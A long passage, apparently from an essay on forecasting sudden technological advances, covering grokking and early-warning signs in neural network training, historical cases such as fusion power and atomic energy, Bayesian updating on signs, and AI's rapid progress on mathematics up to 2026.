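The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. A number x becomes the angle 2πkx/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as x runs from 0 to 112. The network then adds two angles X and Y with identities from school trigonometry, such as

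cos(X + Y) = cos X cos Y − sin X sin Y

An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, as modular addition requires. The network scores each possible answer z, whose angle is Z, by cos(X + Y − Z). The right answer gets the maximum score of 1 for every value of k, but for any one value some wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, which separates the right answer from the wrong ones because different wrong answers score close to 1 for each k.

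Once they knew which values of k mattered, Nanda and colleagues could measure the general method separately from memorisation. They defined two *progress measures*:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the important values of k remain. It shows how well the general method works by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the error after the researchers remove those values. It shows how much the network would suffer without the general method.

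Both measures changed steadily while the test accuracy was still poor. The network was building the general method throughout the apparent pause, but its memorised answers interfered with the result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the sharp rise came during a later clean-up stage, when the general method became strong enough to compete with the memorised one. The clean-up happens because training keeps shrinking the network's weights, and a general rule needs less weight than many memorised sums.

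Boaz Barak and colleagues found something similar in 2022 with odd-or-even tasks like those in Michaud and colleagues' artificial problem. A network that has identified all but one of the relevant digits still does no better than chance, because the remaining digit is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

Barak and colleagues showed that the network was gradually strengthening its connections to the right three digits during the long period without success. That period could otherwise be mistaken for a blind search through the 161,700 possible groups of three among 100 digits. They called the gradual strengthening "hidden progress", a term that Nanda and colleagues adopted.

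The explanation of grokking as a competition between two methods has also produced correct predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes how another team used the explanation to predict two effects and then observed both. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. These results support the explanation, but they don't show when a particular network will grok.

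### Signs found afterwards

A forecaster could not have used restricted loss at the time, because Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to find the important values of k before they could measure earlier versions. The main objection to progress measures is that someone who already knows what an event was and how it came about can easily find something that changed before it. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warnings inside networks is retrospective in this way. They add that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

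One response is to look for a general sign that can be measured without knowing the solution. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over its available directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all ten networks they tested, this measure fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps. Artificially keeping it high delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, so the fall seems to be part of the cause.

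However, it also fell in a simpler type of network that never generalised. The critical value for another task was different (0.655), so an observer would need finished runs of the same task to know what value to watch for. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) tested a different sign by measuring how much the result of training a network on two batches of examples would change if the batches came in the opposite order. This difference rose sharply before grokking in 11 of the 12 networks that grokked a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, but it gave no warning in the twelfth.

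The sign was much less useful for predicting when grokking would happen. On a task about nested brackets, Xu trained several networks with the same settings but different random seeds. In one, the alarm came at step 1,000 and grokking at step 44,000. In another, the alarm came later, at step 13,500, but grokking came sooner, at step 29,000.

Xu reports that the warning time rises very regularly with the total time to grokking. Much of this regularity is automatic, because the alarm usually comes early and the warning time therefore makes up most of the total. A forecaster also does not know the total time when the alarm comes.

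The measure may also give false alarms. In modular arithmetic, it grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never generalised, whereas Xu's alarm required a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute level. Another measure that Xu tested changed before grokking on two tasks but after it on the third.

### Forecasts from weaker models

Some researchers have also used a sign to forecast when an ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could use language models too weak to do a task to predict how strong a model must be to do it.

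Their method relies on *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models acquire an ability at a lower level of general strength than models that only see a few examples in their instructions. More fine-tuning examples lower the required level further. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, and note how strong a model must be to show the ability in each case.
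2. Fit a curve to the results. Snell and colleagues used E = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, E is the prediction error at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants.
3. Follow the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tried this on four tests, using models with 3 billion parameters that were still at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The method worked up to 4.3 times the training compute ahead on a broad exam and 3.9 times ahead on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times ahead on judging grammar and 1.9 times ahead on common-sense questions. Even within those limits, one forecast on school mathematics narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

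If developers quadrupled their training compute each year, a lead of 3.9 or 4.3 times would give about a year's notice, and a lead of 1.9 times would give less than six months. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted a model's results using smaller models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those smaller models were already making some progress on the task, and an ability that has not yet appeared is much harder to forecast.

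Snell and colleagues made these forecasts when the larger models already existed, so they could have chosen details of the method that happened to work. They also made one forecast whose answer was unknown. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

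Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used a component inside the network as the sign. Many language models learn to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text and "A" comes up again, they predict "B". To do this, a model first needs a component that looks back at the previous word. Dong used five models to estimate how long after this component the ability appears, then applied the same formula, unchanged, to six others. The median error was 5%, and between 4% and 13% with other reasonable definitions of when the ability appears. When Dong used 200 randomly chosen components instead, the error was 42.5%, no better than guessing.

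This check makes it unlikely that an arbitrary component would have done as well, which partly answers the objection about hindsight. But the six models were public and had already finished training, so the forecasts were made after the fact.

Dong also controlled when the ability appeared by changing the share of repeated passages in the training text. The ability appeared in all 10 networks trained above a certain share and in none of the 12 trained below it. The share of repeated text is thus a control parameter, and measuring it gives a forecaster more information than a statistical sign alone.

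### Forecasts made in advance

The strictest test is to fix a forecasting rule before the networks exist. Howe (2026) did this for the same ability and component in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. The five public Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired the ability after about 2.1 billion words and word fragments of text, so Howe could not use them to test whether the component predicts differences between training runs.

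Howe therefore trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the component typically appeared about 975 steps earlier. The resulting rule is to expect the ability 825 to 1,125 steps after the component reaches a certain strength.

Howe then trained new networks with different settings, without changing the rule. Its forecasts were right for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks that learned a different artificial language. The forecast range was 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the spread among the original 30 networks, so always guessing the same time would have been right much less often.

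Howe also compared the component with ordinary training loss. Both ranked the networks in almost exactly the order in which they gained the ability, but the loss gave only about 50 steps' warning because it didn't change until the ability had begun to emerge.

Howe next tried to make the rule fail. To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not acquire the ability, for example because their training text contained no repetition. The component did not form in these networks, so the rule gave no false alarms. But Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason. With this language, the component formed in all ten networks that could not acquire the ability, so the rule gave a false alarm for each.

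Also requiring the first traces of the ability itself to appear at the same time removed all ten false alarms. This fix depended on understanding why the component formed.

The fixed delay also failed. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far the network changes at each step, the delay more than doubled. A ratio worked better. The ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number at which the sign appeared. This rule was right for all five networks in a third advance test.

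The forecast is also much less precise. If the sign appears at step 5,500, the forecast ranges from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread among the first 30 networks.

Using the second sign where necessary, Howe counted no false alarms in 33 networks that could not acquire the ability. That is better evidence than most warning signals have, but 33 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 9%. Large technological jumps are so rare that most alarms would be false at that rate.

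Howe recorded the forecasts in a public code repository before running the tests, although no independent body registered them. The results cover one ability in very small networks, and Howe does not claim they apply to the largest models. For most abilities people worry about, nobody knows which component to watch. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it cannot learn the normal delay from a set of similar runs. Howe suggests that companies build a library of training runs in which a particular ability cannot form, so they can at least measure how often a proposed sign gives a false alarm.

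## Judging whether a slow field is about to speed up

Howe could train 30 similar networks and count how often an ability followed a given sign. A field such as fusion power has only one history, so a forecaster has to compare it with other fields. The comparison should include fields that disappointed for decades, because looking only at the famous successes would make slow fields seem more promising than they are.

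### Fields that stayed slow

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. In October 1955 Scientific American reported that the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of an international conference on atomic energy, had predicted energy from controlled fusion within 20 years. Bhabha answered "Twenty minus two" when somebody at the next conference asked him how much longer it would take, according to Modern Power Systems.

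General Electric exhibited a fusion device at the New York World's Fair in 1964. According to Arnoux (2014), in *When fusion was almost there*, it squeezed hot gas for a few millionths of a second, with a flash and a loud bang, and left many visitors convinced that fusion electricity was close. A year later the company concluded that an economically successful fusion power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Others were still hopeful, and a February 1968 article excerpted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* had the heading "Power within 30 years".

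Both deadlines passed, in 1975 and 1998. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small fuel capsule, got 1.5 times as much energy from fusion as the lasers had delivered. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that this ratio, the *gain*, had reached 4.13 by April 2025. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about 2, so even the best shot released only about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* noted in April 2026 that no fusion device had produced more electricity than it consumed. ITER, the large international experiment in France, has postponed its first operation with hot gas from 2025 to at least 2033, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*.

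As of 2026, nobody has confirmed a superconductor that works at room temperature and normal air pressure either. From 1986 to 1988, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 45 kelvin a year. At that rate, it would have reached room temperature, about 293 kelvin, by 1992. Researchers have since found compounds that superconduct at about 250 kelvin, but only under more than a million times normal air pressure. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature and normal pressure, but within a month other laboratories had traced its odd behaviour to an impurity.

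AI was on this list for decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, so both achievements took about four times as long as predicted. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Instead, the British government cut AI funding after a critical report in 1973, and a second boom ended in the late 1980s when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed.

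By 2026 AI had become one of the fastest-improving technologies on record. The early forecasters were badly wrong about the dates but much less wrong about what machines could eventually do. A stalled field may therefore still succeed, only later than predicted, and no one could have told from AI's record up to 1990 whether it would.

### Experts who denied an advance just before it came

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the best-known mistaken denial in a talk in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Today in Science History words this slightly differently, and Nature's account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such expectations "the merest moonshine". His exact wording is therefore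 uncertain, though the date and the word "moonshine" are secure.

Rutherford was describing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but most protons missed, so on average the process lost energy. Europhysics News (2011) points out that the remark is true of single reactions and that only a chain reaction changes the result. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did foresee atomic energy and deliberately played it down because he feared a new weapon, in which case the remark was not an honest forecast.

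On 12 September, the physicist Leo Szilard read the Times report in London and thought of the chain reaction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. He needed an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* quotes his recollection that he did not see how anyone would find one.

Szilard patented the idea and spent years looking for the element. On 21 December 1938, after experiments with indium had failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. In the same week two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, submitted the first evidence that uranium nuclei split, and Fermi's pile started four years later.

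Wilbur Wright, who was even closer to the work, also denied that flight was near. In a November 1908 speech, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that flight would "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the prediction as a thousand years. All three versions are recollections, but they agree that Wilbur made a pessimistic prediction in 1901.

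The Wright brothers had just set a gliding record of 389 feet, but their glider's poor lift had discouraged them. By mid-December, they had used their wind tunnel to show that a number in the lift formula, which engineers had accepted for almost 150 years, was wrong (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*). They made their first powered flight two years later.

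Rutherford and Wright both judged the existing methods fairly well. Their mistake, if Rutherford made one, was applying that judgement to untried methods. But people remember these denials because they failed. General Electric's pessimistic assessment of fusion in 1965 was also an expert denial, and it has held for more than 60 years. A forecaster therefore should not treat an expert's denial as a sign that the advance is near.

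### Six signs and how often they mislead

People who expect a field to speed up usually point to one of six signs. As with early-warning signals, each is useful only if it is rarer in fields that stall. Here is a rough judgement of whether each was present in five cases, of which only the first two were within ten years of their breakthrough:

| Sign | Flight, 1901 | Atomic energy, 1933 | Fusion, 1996 | Superconductors, 1988 | AI, 1965 |
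|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer metric already rising | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical limit far above present performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Single identifiable missing component | Yes | Yes | No | In a sense | No |
| Crude working prototype | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surge of effort | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Success in a similar field | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

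Five hand-picked cases are too few to estimate frequencies from. Still, atomic energy had only two of the signs nine years before the first chain reaction, while AI had five in 1965 and then disappointed people for decades.

Fusion researchers have a good fine-grained measure of progress, the *triple product* of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. It rose by a factor of thousands between the 1960s and the 1990s. The best results came from tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the hot fuel in place with magnets. Wurzel and Hsu date the record tokamak triple product to 1996 and the highest tokamak gain, about 0.67, to 1997. Gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. An observer at the time could reasonably have expected a tokamak to pass a gain of 1 within a few years. None had done so by August 2026, largely because the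 next step needed a much bigger and more expensive machine.

The triple product can also mislead because high density cannot make up for low temperature. One American experiment reached a triple product that would normally imply a gain of about 1, but its fuel was about an eighth as hot as that calculation assumes. At the National Ignition Facility, the shots with the highest gain have lower triple products than an earlier shot, because their fuel blows itself apart sooner. So a forecaster should check that a rise in the metric still means progress toward the goal. Even a high gain would not settle whether fusion can make money. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), an earlier paper by Wurzel and Hsu, calls the conditions for gain only one of many equally important factors.

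**A distant physical limit** is little help in predicting when a field will speed up, because almost every hopeful field has one. Birds fly, the Sun runs on fusion and human brains think, but these facts don't help predict when people will build machines that do the same. A nearby limit is more informative because it rules out large gains. The efficiency of coal power stations, for example, could at most triple.

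**A single missing component.** This looks like the best of the six, but the "component" people name is often the goal restated. For example, saying that room-temperature superconductivity lacks only the right material restates the problem of finding one. Szilard's missing element was different because physicists could test for it without building a reactor. Within months of the discovery of fission, they had measured more than two neutrons from each split uranium nucleus.

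Fusion may now have a component of this kind. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a tokamak called SPARC around magnets made from the same family of ceramics that broke the superconducting record in 1987. Other things being equal, a tokamak's power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of its magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. Shankland (2026) reports in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that the magnets were the only part that outside plasma physicists had doubted. In 2021, the company showed that a large prototype magnet worked. Shankland works for the company, but others can soon check the claim, since SPARC was due to start operating within months of the August article.

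The magnets might be what fusion lacked to reach a gain above 1, but a power station needs a much higher gain. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the European Union's fusion organisation, Fusion for Energy, found that no device yet combines high performance with the duration, repeatability and technology needed to generate electricity.

**A crude prototype** does not by itself show that a field is about to speed up. AI researchers had a program that proved simple theorems in logic by 1956, and General Electric had a fusion device in 1964. The Wrights' glider was stronger evidence because it already did most of what an aeroplane has to do. The General Electric device used far more energy than it released, so it could not do the basic job of a power station.

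**A surge of effort.** Before their first powered flight in 1903, the Wright brothers had rivals whom Smithsonian Magazine calls "far more prominent, better funded men". More effort can bring an advance closer, but people also invest in a field because they hope it will advance soon. Private fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in a year, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026), and about 70% of them expect a plant to sell electricity by the 2030s. Fusion for Energy warns that many such dates are the developers' own targets and have not been independently validated.

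**Success in a similar field.** An argument from success in a similar field, such as Szegedy's analogy with computer vision, needs a reason to think that the two problems are hard in the same way. For example, engineers generated electricity from nuclear fission in 1951, six years after the first fission bomb, but there is still no fusion power station 74 years after the first full fusion bomb exploded in 1952.

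### Turning signs into a probability

Suppose that a field has a 2% chance of a sudden advance in the coming year. This is much higher than the historical rate of large jumps, but it also covers smaller jumps and threshold effects. The forecaster then sees a sign that is three times as likely just before an advance as at other times. Bayes' rule gives the new chance most easily in terms of odds:

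new odds = old odds × 3

A 2% chance of a sudden advance in a given year means odds of 2 to 98. A fairly good sign that triples the odds raises them to 6 to 98, or about 6%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises them to 18 to 98, or about 16%. Even with both signs, there is about an 84% chance that nothing sudden will happen that year.

The starting probability matters as much as the signs. If it is 0.1%, as it is for large jumps in the historical record, the same two signs raise it only to 0.9%.

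It is also easy to overestimate how independent two signs are. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1.8 billion in 2021 because its magnet had worked, so the magnet and the money are nearly one piece of evidence. If the second sign always follows the first, seeing both leaves the chance at 6%.

A missing sign is evidence against an advance. Suppose a sign appears before 60% of advances and in 20% of other years, which gives the ratio of three. Its absence is then half as likely before an advance (40%) as at other times (80%), so not seeing it lowers the chance of an advance from 2% to about 1%. Someone who counts only the signs that are present will nearly always be too optimistic.

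Small yearly chances add up over time. A constant 5% chance each year gives a 40% chance of at least one advance in ten years (1 − 0.95^10). But when the true rate is uncertain, each year without an advance should lower the forecaster's estimate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a year, which averages 5%. The chance of an advance within ten years is then 35%. If ten years pass without one, the higher rate becomes less plausible, and the estimate for the next year falls to 3.4%. Decades of disappointment in fusion should lower estimates in the same way, though a change such as the new magnets can make the older years less relevant.

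### Combining a trend with a sudden advance

Most slow fields have some steady progress as well as some chance of a surprise, and one forecast can include both. Suppose that the trend would bring a field to its goal in about 30 years, with a typical error of five years either way. Suppose also that each year brings an independent 2% chance of an advance that reaches the goal at once. The field misses the goal by a given year only if the trend has not reached it and no such advance has happened, so the two chances of failure multiply:

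| Chance of reaching the goal within | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 25 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | about 0 | about 0 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| Sudden advance alone | 10% | 18% | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| Both | 10% | 18% | 35% | 49% | 73% |

The combined forecast has a median of about 25 years but gives an 18% chance of success within ten. Almost all of that 18% comes from the possible surprise, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. That chance alone would put the median at 34 years, and the trend brings it forward.

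Another forecaster who believes only in a trend, with the same median of 25 years and the same typical error, would give a chance of about 0.1% within ten years. Asking for a single date hides this difference, because both forecasters would answer "25 years" even though only the first would advise a government to prepare now.

The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of an advance and on the size of that advance. If the yearly chance is 5%, the median falls to between 13 and 14 years. A jump worth only ten years of progress would move the trend's expected date from year 30 to year 20 and add almost nothing to the chance of reaching the goal within ten years. The National Ignition Facility's 2022 experiment was a limited breakthrough of this kind, because it passed a famous threshold but left most of the work on a power station still to do.

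### How long a change of slope takes to confirm

A sudden jump in a technology's performance is visible immediately, whereas a faster rate of improvement has only a small effect at first. If the yearly rate doubles from 10% to 20%, after one year the technology is 10 percentage points ahead of its old trend, which is about as much as random variation moves it in an ordinary year at the old rate.

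The lead grows in proportion to the number of years n, while the accumulated shocks grow only with its square root, so the change eventually stands out. If Δ is the rise in the yearly rate, the expected lead is nΔ. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model gives a typical error of K√(n + n²/m), where K is again the typical shock and m the number of past changes. The table shows when the expected lead reaches twice the typical error:

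| New yearly rate (old rate 10%) | Old rate known exactly | Old rate estimated from 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 years | 34 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 1 year |

Measuring more often does not help much. In this model, the shocks in twelve monthly figures add up to the same total as the shock in one yearly figure, so a forecaster with one metric has to wait to separate the slope from the noise. Tracking several metrics with independent noise can shorten the wait. With four such metrics, a forecaster who knew the old rates would need only a quarter of the time.

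The delay has been shorter in AI, where progress is fast compared with its yearly variation. Even so, Epoch AI's report of strong evidence for an acceleration came 19 months after the first reasoning models.

Forecasters can change their minds before a speed-up is confirmed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the rate has just doubled from 10% to 20%, and the next year's gain is exactly 20%. The chance rises to about 16%. After four such years it is about 45%, still just under even, because four lucky years at the old rate remain a plausible explanation.

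### Deciding in advance what would count

Once the outcome is known, almost anyone can find signs that preceded a surprise or reasons for a delay. A forecaster can avoid explaining events only in hindsight by writing down beforehand an observation to look for, a deadline, and a source that will settle whether it occurred. The forecaster can also record how likely the observation would be if the field were about to speed up, and how likely if it were not.

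For example, a forecaster might start with a 10% chance that fusion is about to speed up, and watch for a published measurement showing that SPARC has achieved a gain above 1 by the end of 2028. If the forecaster gives this result a 60% chance if fusion is about to speed up and 20% otherwise, its overall chance is 24%. The forecast should rise to 25% if the result happens and fall to about 5% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts average exactly 10%. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after success but leave it unchanged after failure has made a mistake, because the average would then be higher than the starting figure.

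Company deadlines can also serve as evidence, but only if meeting or missing them is informative. Helion, another American fusion company, has contracted to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028. In February 2026, Power Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* reported that its chief executive was still aiming for 2028. In September, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was quietly hedging on its timeline. A forecaster who thinks fusion companies nearly always miss their dates, even in a field that is about to speed up, should learn very little if Helion misses this one. Electricity delivered on time would be much stronger evidence, and the forecaster should write down now how far it would move the estimate.

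## Mathematics from 2019 to 2026

Nobody knows yet whether fusion is about to speed up, but mathematics has already gone from slow progress to fast, so its record can be used to test both the explanations and the forecasts. In 2019 Buzzard's colleagues could fairly say that they had learned nothing new from computers. By the end of 2026 AI systems had settled hundreds of open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics.

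### From school arithmetic to Olympiad gold

In 2021 OpenAI trained a language model on primary-school word problems and tested it on new ones. It got 55% right, while a group of children aged nine to twelve got 60%. By 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

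Buzzard (2023) compared language models with proof assistants in *Will computers prove theorems?*, the slides for a talk to undergraduates that March. He asked ChatGPT to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7. Its answer was "very wrong", though much like what an undergraduate might write. Lean had a correct proof, but only because a person had written one for another proof assistant and a program had translated it. Buzzard put both kinds of software at school or early undergraduate level. Language models worked without help but soon produced nonsense, whereas proof assistants were extremely accurate but needed a human guide. He suggested combining them to offset these weaknesses.

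In 2024, Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof learned by trying to prove a very large number of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, which was close to what Szegedy had proposed. At the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. But people had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and the programs needed up to three days for a problem, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

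A year later, an OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The model worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limits.

In research, however, mathematicians had never learned anything profound from language models, Buzzard (2025) said in a lecture that September, *Where is mathematics going?*. He said that neither language models nor proof assistants had had a "Deep Blue moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He no longer thought that a shortage of Lean code to train on was an obstacle. But Lean still lacked many of the definitions that modern research uses, and a language model that wrote them might get them wrong without anyone noticing.

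### From small open problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In January 2026, language models began to solve problems from a well-known list left by Paul Erdős. The first ones they solved were easy by research standards. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Epoch AI's podcast interview *Daniel Litt* that the open problems AI had solved by then were at the level of a middling or easy Olympiad problem.

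In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own research whose proofs they had kept secret. Publicly available models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought an unreleased model had probably solved five or six, with some help from experts. Buzzard had forecast in 2020 that computers would be helping with lemmas by about 2030, so this part of his forecast was coming true about four years early.

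In May, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gave GPT-5.5 Pro some questions that interested him. In under two hours, it extended an MIT student's result. Haggstrom reports in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that Gowers judged the work to be worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

The first famous problem was resolved on 20 May. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes at second hand the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who explained that most people who had worked on the problem believed Erdős and so tried to prove him right. The model persisted in using known techniques to look for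 a counterexample, an approach they had dismissed.

More results followed at shorter and shorter intervals:

- In July a mathematician at Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, which Claude Fable had found. The conjecture says that a map made of polynomials has an inverse made of polynomials if it stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. The counterexample fits in a tweet, as Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports.
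- In August OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems from an early version of its model Astra. It had tried other major problems without success.
- On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. This is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a reward of a million dollars. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were working on a rival proof, and the credit is disputed.
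- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of problems.
- On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers spread out. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

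OpenAI's October release had included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edges of a wider strip. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that he had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

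The 2026 results came roughly in order of difficulty. Ten months passed between the easy Erdős problems and the Riemann hypothesis, and something of intermediate importance happened almost every month. Christiano's argument for small steps would predict this pattern. But progress was so quick that many mathematicians experienced it as a single event. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) points out that there had been plenty of signs all summer, yet the Navier–Stokes announcement felt sudden to many people.

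### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In 2019 Buzzard thought that a team with ten years and $100 million could formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He later began the work himself with about £1 million over five years, according to a German news report, Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer*.

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that the model took 11 days to turn the proof into 13 million lines of Lean. Lean's mathematics library had about a fiftieth as many lines in April 2020. Buzzard congratulated the company on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), and acknowledged in the title that Anthropic had beaten him to it. He noted that Anthropic had used an exposition of the original argument from 1995, while he was formalizing a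 more modern proof.

The formal proof arrived after seven years, so the 2019 estimate was not wrong about the date, but it was wrong about how the work would be done. Buzzard had assumed that people would have to add the definitions to Lean one at a time, and as late as September 2025 he regarded the missing ones as the main obstacle. Anthropic's model developed the missing theory itself, including parts of number theory that Buzzard's post lists. A forecaster who had tracked how many volunteers there were and how fast they added definitions would therefore have measured the wrong thing.

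### What the test scores show

The number of famous problems solved by AI is a poor measure of whether progress was sudden or gradual, because it stood at zero for years. Test scores go back further. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with hundreds of new problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models solved about 2% of them, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*.

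A month later OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that the released version scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Both the model version and the problem set had changed in between.

Epoch AI then added Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally hard problems, two of which it made public. These are some of the leading scores on the rest:

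| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | 1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |

The March figure comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and the June figure from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The figures differ by 50 percentage points over three months, but the test also changed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

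This change can explain only part of the improvement between March and June. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% means about 18 right answers out of 48. If it was impossible to score on any of the 19 faulty problems, all 18 came from the other 29, which would be a score of 62%. The March score to compare with June's 88% is therefore between 38% and 62%, so the real improvement was between 26 and 50 percentage points.

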